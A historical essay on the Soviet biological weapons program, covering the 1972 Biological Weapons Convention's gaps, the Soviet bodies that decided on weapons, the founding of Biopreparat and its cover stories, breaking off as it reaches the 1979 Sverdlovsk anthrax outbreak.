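# Soviet weapons programs that outlasted arms treaties: Biopreparat, the defense industry and what they imply for limits on AI

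## The treaty and the Soviet bodies that decided on weapons

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program from 1928 until at least 1992. Its scientists turned bacteria, viruses and toxins into weapons against people, livestock and crops. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty open to all states that outlawed making a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Moscow, London and Washington were the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep the original text and receive other states' ratifications. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Leonid Brezhnev led the party from 1964 to 1982.

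The Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons but expanded its program to make them, and kept the program going for some seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. In the 1980s the same government overruled its generals and arms makers when it scrapped whole classes of missiles and conceded that one of its radars broke a different treaty, so contempt for treaties in general does not explain the biological program very well. The contrast matters for proposals to limit AI, which would also have to hold against agencies with a stake in continuing the work. Part of the explanation lies in the Convention's wording, and part in the handful of bodies that decided what weapons the Soviet Union built.

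### What the Convention requires

In Article I of the Convention, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons and equipment for spreading such agents in war. The Convention does not list forbidden microbes. Whether a culture of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on the reason for having it, so a vaccine laboratory may keep one but a bomb plant may not. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Its great merit is that it covers agents nobody had thought of in 1972, including those that genetic engineering would soon make possible.

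Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their agents, toxins, weapons and delivery equipment, or turn them to peaceful use. For the Soviet Union, that period ended in December 1975. The article does not mention laboratories, factories or the people who work in them, so a state could comply and still keep much of what it would need to restart a weapons program.

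Articles V and VI cover suspected violations. Article V commits members to consult each other and cooperate when a problem arises, but it sets no timetable and provides no inspectors. Members did not agree on a procedure for calling a consultative meeting until 1986. Article VI lets a member take a complaint to the UN Security Council and requires all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of its own laboratories. No government used Article VI until 2022, when Russia invoked it to press a debunked allegation about laboratories in Ukraine.

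Britain had wanted a stricter treaty. In 1968 it proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the idea gained support after the United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union resisted the separation until March 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans, and the two governments submitted identical drafts that August. Leitenberg points out that their text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. (Verification means the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance.) Because the treaty did not ban research, scientists could study how to make a pathogen more dangerous and describe the work as groundwork for a vaccine. The treaty also does not define where research becomes development. Without inspections, other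 governments had to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and defectors to check compliance.

Even inspections might not have settled every case, because most biological work is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Ballistic missiles are easier to monitor because they are large and have one main use, and their silos can be counted in satellite images. But a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the staff need much the same training. A purely defensive program also has a legitimate reason to handle the most dangerous strains, since its vaccines must protect against them. Quantity is a better clue than type, but a mobilization plant, which makes civilian goods in peacetime and stands ready to switch to weapons, holds no suspicious quantity of anything until the order comes. Inspectors can examine equipment and count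 stock, but to judge purpose they have to rely on documents, budgets and what the staff tell them, and a state that is cheating will have prepared all of those.

This difficulty has limits, though. The Soviet program had bomblets for scattering microbes and an island for testing them in the open air, neither of which has a medical use. Inspectors with the right to visit any site at short notice would probably have found something of that kind eventually, but the Convention gave nobody that right.

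### From proposal to decree to factory

Soviet weapons decisions passed through two parallel hierarchies. The Communist Party set policy, and the government ran the economy. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) describes the main bodies and their informal influence, based on interviews with people who had worked in them.

| Body | Where it sat | Part in weapons decisions |
|---|---|---|
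| Politburo | Top of the party | Gave final approval to major programs |
| Defense Council | State body under the party leader | Eight to ten senior political, industrial and military figures who met about three times a year |
| Defense Industry Department | Staff of the party's Central Committee | Supervised weapons development and production for the party |
| Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) | Council of Ministers, the government | Coordinated weapons work across ministries |
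| Nine defense industry ministries | Government | Ran the design bureaus and factories |
| General Staff | Ministry of Defense | Planned for war and stated what weapons the forces needed |

Soviet leaders created the Military-Industrial Commission in December 1957. Its first chairman was Dmitry Ustinov, who had run arms production since 1941. Leonid Smirnov, a former director of the huge missile factory at Dnepropetrovsk in Ukraine, held the post from 1963 to 1985. Yuri Maslyukov followed until 1988, and then Igor Belousov, previously the minister of shipbuilding. Outsiders knew little about the commission. Almost thirty years after its creation, a CIA overview of the Soviet weapons industry, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Terrorism* (1986) folder, listed Ustinov only as "possibly" the founding chairman.

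The CIA had better information about the size of the industry. Around 50 major design bureaus had between 150 and 200 weapon systems in development at any one time, and about 150 main plants assembled the finished weapons. Since 1965 the plants had delivered more than 50,000 tanks, 50,000 aircraft, 9,600 strategic ballistic missiles and 270 submarines. Weapons procurement absorbed 7 to 8 percent of Soviet national product and about a third of the output of the machine-building sector. It was ordinary for Soviet weapons organizations to make civilian products too. The same ministries made refrigerators, baby carriages and tape recorders, and the Dnepropetrovsk center produced tractors as well as missiles. Brezhnev said in 1971 that 42 percent of the defense industries' output was civilian, though some Western analysts thought he was talking about a single ministry.

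A program usually began with a requirement from the armed forces. The responsible ministry gave the job to one of its design bureaus, whose chief designer drew up a plan with subcontractors, a schedule and the main capital costs. The commission oversaw the decision papers, which named every participant, deadline and cost, and got the agencies to settle their disagreements before the papers went to the leadership. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers then issued a joint decree signed by the party's General Secretary and the head of government. Gosplan, the state planning committee, wrote the money and materials into the next five-year plan. Tens of thousands of military representatives stationed at the plants checked that the product met its specifications.

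That one decree was equivalent to Pentagon approval, a presidential order of priority and several years of funding from Congress combined. Congress also reconsidered each major American program every year in the budget. Soviet leaders did not do this with theirs, which made Soviet programs hard to stop. The CIA paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library gives the example of the MiG-25, an interceptor that Soviet designers began in order to counter the B-70, a planned American high-altitude bomber. The United States canceled the B-70 in the early 1960s, but Soviet factories still built hundreds of MiG-25s. The analysts thought the momentum of the authorization process was probably the main reason. Secrecy also made programs harder to stop, because defense managers could claim resources without justifying the claim to anyone who wanted them for something else.

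Biological weapons did not fit well into this system. The nine ministries covered aircraft, missiles, ships, nuclear weapons, munitions, ground weapons and several kinds of electronics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that none of them worked in modern biotechnology when the leadership decided to expand the biological weapons program. The program's institutes belonged instead to the ministries of defense, health and agriculture and, from 1974, to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. So biological weapons had no powerful ministry to lobby for them, but few of the officials who usually handled weapons decisions knew enough to object. Zilinskas thinks that the Defense Industry Department and even the Military-Industrial Commission probably had no part in the original decision. The commission took on important responsibilities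 for the expanded program once it existed, and Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote the standard history, judge that the program could not have kept going without the commission.

### Who controlled procurement

The best evidence of who won when the agencies disagreed is *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) assembled for the Pentagon from interviews with retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials. Most of the interviews took place in the early 1990s, while the Soviet state was collapsing or had just collapsed.

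General Andrian Danilevich spent 25 years on the General Staff and directed the writing of its main manual on strategy. In the interview record at the National Security Archive, he said that Brezhnev had little interest in military affairs and was "very weak" at deciding them. Brezhnev left them to the minister of defense, who was free to define what forces the country needed. Danilevich had watched Brezhnev take part in a 1972 nuclear exercise in which he had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev went pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, several times whether the button would have any real effect.

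Vitalii Tsygichko, a former colonel who had modeled nuclear war for military intelligence, gave Hines and colleagues a similar account in December 1990. He said Brezhnev's Politburo delegated all military matters to the Ministry of Defense, including what to buy. The military also defined the threat that the purchases were supposed to meet, which gave it an obvious conflict of interest, and Tsygichko said that nobody in the Politburo seriously challenged it.

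After hearing all the witnesses, Hines nevertheless concluded that weapons producers dominated procurement and that the uniformed military, supposedly their customer, had less influence. Western observers had generally assumed the reverse. The Chief of the General Staff was the only serving officer who routinely sat on the Defense Council to represent the operational forces, and a former Aviation Ministry official called the council an instrument of the Military-Industrial Commission. Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who became a senior official in the Defense Industry Department, said that his department had the largest say in procurement and gave industry's interests more weight than the General Staff's. When he brought his superiors evidence of waste, they told him not to concern himself with it.

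Kataev also said that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of the Dnepropetrovsk factory, once asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, Makarov replied that if the ministry didn't take them, "how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took the missiles. This is a single anecdote, but other witnesses described the same habit on a much larger scale. One retired missile officer said that the country fielded up to twelve types of intercontinental missile at once because rival designers each got their way. In the summer of 1969 Brezhnev assembled 50 to 60 officials near Yalta to choose between two competing designs, later known in the West as the SS-17 and the SS-19, but the Soviet Union built both.

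These accounts agree that the Politburo stood back, but they differ over who decided in its place. The answer probably changed in 1976, when Grechko died and Ustinov succeeded him. After that, decisions left to the minister of defense were made by the country's leading arms industrialist. One general recalled that the military felt it "had been taken over by the enemy". The commission began to receive weapons funds directly, and the armed services had to apply to it or to the ministry for money. Tsygichko himself said that the commission won nearly all its disputes with the General Staff. The military had more power to refuse projects under Grechko, who stopped work on a rail-mobile missile and disbanded the scientific committee that had endorsed it.

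The retired officers interviewed had a motive to blame industry for the waste, but men from the industrial side, including Kataev, said much the same. Many of the interview records are based on the interviewer's notes because the subjects often disliked tape recorders, and Hines and colleagues concede that coverage is uneven. A larger gap for the biological program is that, as Zilinskas points out, the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes. He concludes that the Politburo left the decision on biological weapons to the Ministry of Defense, and within it to the General Staff, but he is reasoning from testimony mainly about nuclear forces. That seems a fair inference for 1971, when Grechko was minister and no biological industry was applying pressure from below, but no document or participant has confirmed it.

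### The Big Five and the Little Five

In the early 1970s, as talks with the United States on strategic weapons got under way, the Politburo set up a commission to settle Soviet negotiating positions. It became known as the Big Five, though Hines lists six original members: Ustinov as chairman, Grechko for the Ministry of Defense, Andrei Gromyko for the Foreign Ministry, Yuri Andropov for the KGB, Leonid Smirnov for the Military-Industrial Commission, and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who in effect sat in for Brezhnev. The commission had almost the same members as the informal group that decided which weapons to build.

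An interdepartmental group of officials, the Little Five, worked below the Big Five. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), a guide to the documents he left to the Hoover Institution, lists the five bodies represented: the Ministry of Defense, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee, which sent people from both its defense and its foreign relations departments. About 30 to 40 people attended the meetings. They drafted resolutions for the leadership and instructions for Soviet delegations, and left the more important questions to the Big Five. Kataev belonged to the Little Five from 1974 to 1990, while overseeing the development and production of submarine-launched missiles at the Defense Industry Department. He therefore helped write limits on weapons that he was also responsible for getting built.

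Working this way had practical advantages. The officials who understood a missile best were the ones who made or deployed it, and agencies that had agreed to a limit had less reason to obstruct it later. But it also gave the builders of the weapons a chance to weaken proposals before they reached the leadership. Officials were still writing proposals jointly in August 1990, when five of them sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a paper on future nuclear and space arms talks. The five were Lev Zaikov, whose office hosted the Big Five's discussions, the foreign minister, the defense minister, the head of the KGB, and Belousov of the Military-Industrial Commission.

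This kind of procedure works only if the participants know about the program under discussion. Biological weapons were classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because, as Zilinskas explains, the program was about to become illegal under international law and the government could not acknowledge it in any way. He thinks it likely that only a few people on the General Staff itself knew of the planned expansion between 1969 and 1971. Diplomats in the Little Five could dispute the number of warheads on a missile, but in the 1970s they could not dispute a biological weapons program they were not cleared to hear about. The treaty should have brought the Foreign Ministry into the debate, but it gave the program's managers a reason to exclude the ministry.

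Two officials in this history were named Smirnov. Leonid Smirnov, a civilian, chaired the Military-Industrial Commission and sat in the Big Five. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who had a medical background, ran the biological weapons program as head of the General Staff's Seventh Directorate from 1954 and of its successor, the small Fifteenth Directorate, from the early 1970s. Both men left their posts in 1985.

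## The decision to expand biological weapons and the creation of Biopreparat, 1969 to 1979

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program was small. Its scientists had turned nine agents into weapons since 1928, including the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, but had achieved little of importance for several years. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who moved into the weapons program in the early 1970s, told Zilinskas that the results were so poor that the military command considered closing it. Domaradskij was still running a civilian plague institute at the time, so he probably heard about the commanders' doubts secondhand.

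In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000) reports that the party and the government reviewed what they took to be a large and successful American program in chemical and biological weapons, and called for matching Soviet preparations in a decree of August 1967. Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, could not obtain the decree and found only an entry for it in the index to closed Central Committee files. Zilinskas quotes this finding in support of Domaradskij, but it seems instead to show that the leaders wanted more biological weapons work at a time when their scientists were delivering very little.

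The program's managers had trouble arguing for it because most senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Another problem was that most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology. This was a legacy of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who from the 1930s had used doctored data to convince Stalin that his farming technique would double or triple crop yields. Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, backed Lysenko and banned teaching Mendel's laws of inheritance and Darwin's theory of natural selection. Lysenko lost his protection when Khrushchev fell in 1964, but his followers still ran many laboratories. Some geneticists had survived by taking jobs under false pretenses at physics and chemistry institutes. One such group, at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, grew into the Institute of Molecular Genetics.

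### Ovchinnikov's memorandum

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist with unusually good political connections. He was born in 1934, joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970. Soon afterwards he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo and also advised the Military-Industrial Commission. The party had to approve senior scientific appointments, so Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov had probably met Brezhnev by then.

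Ovchinnikov knew Western scientists and could see how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Only the state had serious money for catching up, and he seems to have decided that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. Serguei Popov, a former Biopreparat scientist, recalled him saying that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The Wall Street Journal had printed a similar remark, about vaccines and a virus, in 1984. Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal.

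Ovchinnikov made his case in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. The main source on it is Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy. He said that Ovchinnikov had modeled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin to build nuclear weapons in secret cities, and that Ovchinnikov asked for a similar long-term commitment to biology, calling it vital to national defense. Pasechnik was sure that Ovchinnikov would not have sent it without support from Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy. Leitenberg attributes the memorandum to four scientists, including the biochemist Aleksandr Baev.

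The technology Ovchinnikov was offering did not yet exist. The Swiss microbiologist Werner Arber had discovered enzymes that cut DNA in 1968, but Paul Berg's laboratory in the United States did not publish the first experiments joining DNA from different sources until 1972. By then the Soviet leadership had already approved the expansion. Baev later wrote that he had sensed something important was coming, partly from a 1969 paper on isolating a group of genes and partly from news that the US Congress was funding genetics. These men forecast the biology well, but the weapons took much longer than the science. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2014, Leitenberg said that the program succeeded in engineering new properties into microbes only between about 1984 and 1990. The military never stockpiled the modified microbes, and its stocks still consisted of the older, unmodified strains.

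The one good written record of Ovchinnikov's access to Brezhnev comes from Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and took notes. Ovchinnikov said he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology and undo Lysenko's damage. He spoke of medicine and agriculture but did not mention weapons, as would be expected with an American visitor.

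Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and steer money to the scientists he favored. Vadim Ivanov, who later ran Ovchinnikov's institute, gave a friendlier account to a Russian newspaper in 2013. He said that Ovchinnikov had convinced the country's leaders of the need for "biosecurity", and that five institutes of the Academy then received work under secret decrees. Ivanov had good reason to describe the program as defensive, so his agreement with the former weapons scientists that Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership is significant.

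### Smirnov's case in the General Staff

Ovchinnikov also needed the support of the General Staff, which decided what new technology the armed forces would adopt. The advocate for biological weapons there was Yefim Smirnov, whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov, an army doctor born in 1904, had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War. He evacuated roughly 100,000 wounded men from Kharkov on empty trains and trucks returning from the front, and Stalin rewarded him with a decoration normally reserved for field commanders. He was minister of health from 1947 until Stalin demoted him in 1952.

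Smirnov's opponents in the Ministry of Defense complained that the program was not solving any problems and that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need it. They gained another argument in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, partly on the grounds that such weapons had little military use. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov responded by telling his colleagues that the Americans had lied, had moved the work into companies and universities, and were now applying the new genetics to it. Senior officers could not easily disprove this claim, and it gave those who had doubted the old program a reason to support a new one.

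No record of these discussions is public, and some of the supporting evidence is weak. Zilinskas cites a 1970 article in a US Army journal whose author speculated about "ethnic weapons", agents that would harm only some populations. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would have signaled official approval, so Soviet officers may well have read the American one the same way. He also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of working on "genetic weapons", but it was published too late to have influenced the decision in 1971. At most it is evidence of what Soviet officers later believed, or wanted Americans to think they believed.

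### The decrees of 1971 to 1974

The Soviet leadership approved the expansion in a top secret decree at the end of 1971, though Zilinskas places the decision sometime between 1969 and 1971. The decree gave high priority to the military use of modern biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Zilinskas writes that Smirnov's new Fifteenth Directorate was formally based on a Ministry of Defense decree of 11 January 1973 and a Central Committee decision of 25 June 1973. If these dates are right, the ministry acted more than five months before the party formally did.

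On 24 April 1974 the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, issued the order that created Biopreparat. That year the leadership also issued a second decree, for the civilian economy, on speeding up biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. It funded real civilian research, and it must also have made the sudden Soviet interest in fermenters and molecular biologists look less odd.

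The evidence for these years is much thinner than for the 1980s. The 1971 decree is still secret, and none of the officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people for their 2012 history. The scientists came from the civilian side and were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. The evidence for the memorandum, Brezhnev's enthusiasm and the quarrel in the General Staff is mainly secondhand. Internal Soviet papers are much better evidence, but the Central Committee documents that Leitenberg used begin in 1986. The National Security Archive has posted papers from the same late period, including a May 1990 memorandum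 to Gorbachev about biological weapons. Ivanov's account helps a little with the earlier years. He listed joint party and government decrees from 1973, 1981 and 1985, and the 2012 history reprints one dated 24 June 1981.

### Why the leadership agreed

Zilinskas finds six factors behind the decision:

1. The older program already existed. Even if it was ineffective, it gave the advocates of genetic engineering institutes and staff to build on.
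2. The country had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so an organization like Biopreparat would not look out of place.
3. Leading biologists convinced Brezhnev and other Politburo members that the Soviet Union had to import the new techniques to match American weapons work.
4. The armed forces wanted any military technology that appeared in the West, and under Brezhnev they had plenty of money for it.
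5. The General Staff thought that advanced biological weapons could improve its position in a war with the United States or China.
6. The leaders had a good chance of keeping the program secret, and so of appearing to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Under the fourth factor, Zilinskas adds that the General Staff probably did not oppose weapons made with the new biology. This is hard to reconcile with the faction that wanted the program closed, unless those officers objected only to the old methods. Some officers may have stayed unconvinced. Leitenberg believes that the Ministry of Defense was not enthusiastic about the decision, and its institutes kept using traditional selection techniques for part of their work.

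The fifth factor is the most speculative, because nobody has established what the weapons were for. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic forces. It also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. General Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the west. When Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked the weapons scientists about targets, many named China, though they were guessing from conversations with military colleagues. Zilinskas suggests that the weapons might also have been meant for use against Americans who survived a nuclear exchange, but that would have required a delivery system that could reach North America. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military had only aircraft sprays and air-dropped bomblets, which could not reach any part of the United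 States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe or China. Either the General Staff expected missile warheads to come later, or it approved a very expensive program without a clear plan for using the weapons.

Secrecy also had a military disadvantage, since a country cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. But once the Soviet Union had signed the Convention, it could not possess biological weapons openly. A secret program could still give it the advantage of surprise against countries that had given up their own programs. The program may also have helped Brezhnev at home. He was improving relations with the United States against some internal opposition, and he reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credits and technology for a while but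 would continue its massive military programs. Zilinskas suggests that the biological program was useful to Brezhnev as proof that he meant this. That is plausible, but no one has shown that Brezhnev made the connection.

### The role of the Military-Industrial Commission

Historians disagree about whether the Military-Industrial Commission took part in the original decision. Zilinskas thinks it probably did not. Leitenberg has argued that it must have, through its connections to the scientists who proposed it. He also names senior commission officials among those responsible for maintaining the program after the treaty, alongside the Fifteenth Directorate and a small group of senior scientists in the Academy.

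There are reasons to take the second argument seriously. Ovchinnikov advised the commission, although it is uncertain when he began. Keldysh, who is said to have supported him, regularly dealt with the commission's chairman, Leonid Smirnov, on other weapons. The expansion also needed approval from the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, and the commission normally handled the papers for such decisions. It would have been unusual to build dozens of secret laboratories and factories without telling the commission, which coordinated military construction and supply.

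All of this evidence is circumstantial, however. No witness places a commission official in the discussions of 1970 and 1971, while several describe the scientists and Yefim Smirnov pressing for the program. Most likely, the commission's leaders knew about the proposal and did not object, but others pushed for it. Once the laboratories and plants existed, the commission had a large new enterprise to supervise, and its officials had the same reasons to protect it as any other part of the weapons industry.

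### American renunciation and American deception

Soviet officials had public evidence that the United States had ended its program. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal of the weapons between 1970 and 1972, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial, but Nicholas Wade wrote in *Science* that the delegation saw the building much as the Army had left it because the conversion had hardly begun.

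The suspicion that the work had moved elsewhere was wrong but not absurd. Before 1969 the US Army had placed 288 biological warfare contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 companies, as it told Congress in 1977. A Soviet analyst who knew about some of these contracts could have imagined the program continuing without military laboratories. Every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers said that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas believes the heads of the KGB and Soviet military intelligence had the raw reports and knew the American program was over, but did not necessarily pass this on. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped the General Staff get money for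 the projects it wanted.

American agencies made this worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement they added a claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. Leitenberg says that they passed these messages through a double agent, and that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, about six months before the Central Committee approved the Soviet expansion. One of the channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff asked whether the deception had backfired.

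In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake". As the Federation of American Scientists summarized their argument, it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News, in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), quoted a stronger passage, in which they wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, though, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception "did not affect Soviet decision-making" about violating the treaty. He told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing that his written statement was a summary of the book, but it was more definite than the book on this point.

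Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. He also noted that the Central Committee documents never mention the American messages, and that Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where the supposed program could have operated. These grounds are reasonable but not conclusive. The documents begin fifteen years after the decision, and Leitenberg says they do not help answer the question. Ovchinnikov died in 1988 and Smirnov in 1989, so neither could tell researchers what he had believed in 1971.

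The two positions are also about slightly different questions. Intelligence reports could have led the Soviet military to make more anthrax without determining whether the country would break the treaty. Leitenberg is probably right that the deception was not decisive in the choice to break it, because Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology whatever the Americans were doing, and Soviet officers already distrusted Nixon's announcement. But Smirnov needed to persuade doubters that the American program was still running, and from late 1969 to mid-1971 two American agencies were supplying evidence for that claim. Someone in Moscow very likely used it.

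### The branches, the plants and the people

The expanded program had four main branches, with between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities altogether. Work on weapons against people had the code name Ferment. The branches looked like this by the 1980s:

| Branch | Main sites | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea | Bacterial and viral weapons, production and open-air tests |
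| Biopreparat | Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany and Stepnogorsk | Research with the new genetic methods; standby production |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Institutes for animal and plant diseases | Weapons against livestock and crops, under the code name Ekology |
| Ministry of Health | Anti-plague institutes, including those at Saratov, Rostov and Volgograd | Defensive research; microbes and data for the other branches |

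Biopreparat had five main institutes. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, studied bacteria, and those at Koltsovo in Siberia, at the institute later known as Vector, studied viruses. Those at Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad worked on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and those at Lyubuchany studied the immune system. The fifth institute, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was a development and production base. The institutes were officially civilian, but they took their orders from the Fifteenth Directorate, and Biopreparat's first head, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a major general in the reserves.

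In *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, Zilinskas (2006) writes that he knows of no country except the Soviet Union that gave a civilian health agency a role in offensive biological warfare. The Soviet Union had done so since 1928. The Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes existed to protect people from dangerous diseases, and most of their staff did only that. But their researchers had orders to inform Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense when they collected an especially virulent microbe in the field. Military analysts also monitored the institutes' research and asked the Health Ministry for anything that looked useful. KGB officers once broke into the office safe of a plague researcher at Rostov and took all his handwritten notes.

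Biopreparat's factories followed an older model, the mobilization plant, which could start production when ordered. The government began building one at Berdsk in Siberia in 1957 and ordered another at Omutninsk the next year. Both passed to Biopreparat in June 1974. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants in the expanded program. Together they could have begun producing agents on a scale of thousands of tons within a year of an order.

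American intelligence understood the principle fairly well by the mid-1980s. In the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a heavily redacted interagency assessment, analysts reported that Soviet institutes would keep small seed cultures and ship them to selected civilian plants when needed. They thought the plants could probably convert in days to weeks, so the military would not need large long-term stocks. They also saw the difficulty this posed for the Biological Weapons Convention, since in peacetime the Soviet Union could limit itself to research and testing that it might defend as protective. The analysts wrote this before Pasechnik defected, so it is useful evidence independent of him. But their confidence alone is not a reason to believe them, because they also treated as proven an accusation that Soviet allies had used toxins in Southeast Asia, which Canada,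 Britain, Sweden and Australia could not confirm with their own chemical tests.

Estimates of the number of people involved vary, mostly because they count different branches. Common figures are 30,000 to 40,000 for Biopreparat and up to 65,000 for the whole program. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director before he defected in 1992, told Congress that Biopreparat had over half of the program's personnel, which roughly fits both figures (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). He was better placed to count Biopreparat's staff than the military's. All of these figures also include people whose work had nothing to do with weapons, because Biopreparat made vaccines, antibiotics and other ordinary medicines. The number of people who knowingly worked on weapons was far smaller.

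### The cover stories

The Soviet term for a cover story was a legend, and Biopreparat's institutes had two. The open legend, told to local residents and most outsiders, was that the institute did civilian research. About 15 percent of the work was in fact civilian, which helped make the story believable. The closed legend, told in confidence to people who had noticed the guards and the secrecy, was that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance, called F clearance, officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. By Leitenberg's figures, about 30 of Vector's 4,200 employees had it.

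The closed legend was convincing because the defensive program it described was real. In the 1950s and 1960s the Health Ministry had set up five "problem commissions" to deal with plague, cholera and other dangerous diseases. The fifth, Problem 5, was responsible for protecting the population against biological weapons. It operated from the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow and was classified top secret. Zilinskas found that generals ran it and the Ministry of Defense chose its tasks. Most of the scientists doing this work did not know that Problem 5 existed. If a regional official asked about a nearby Biopreparat institute, its managers could say that it was doing secret defensive work, and the official had no way to tell whether this was true. The same explanation would have worked on a foreign inspector, because the Convention permits defensive research.

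It is unclear how many people believed the legends. Domaradskij, who helped direct Biopreparat's research, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former employees have an interest in saying that they did not know, but Domaradskij may have assumed that others saw as much as he did from his senior position. Specialists who handled dangerous bacteria every day could probably guess more than they were cleared to know, while technicians and builders had much less evidence.

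Scientists at the military institutes knew about the Convention, and their superiors told them that the Americans were violating it. But Biopreparat scientists have said that nobody told them about the Convention. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the Convention had come into force, but did not print Article I, which bans the weapons, or Article II, which requires their destruction.

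## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 and its concealment

In April 1979, four years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, anthrax spores escaped from the Ministry of Defense's biological institute in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The city, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants and lay 1,400 km east of Moscow. The institute occupied Compound 19, a military settlement of about 5,000 people in the south of the city. An army base, Compound 32, stood next to it, and beyond that were a neighborhood of small houses and a ceramics factory. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat and never officially withdrew that explanation.

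### What happened in the city

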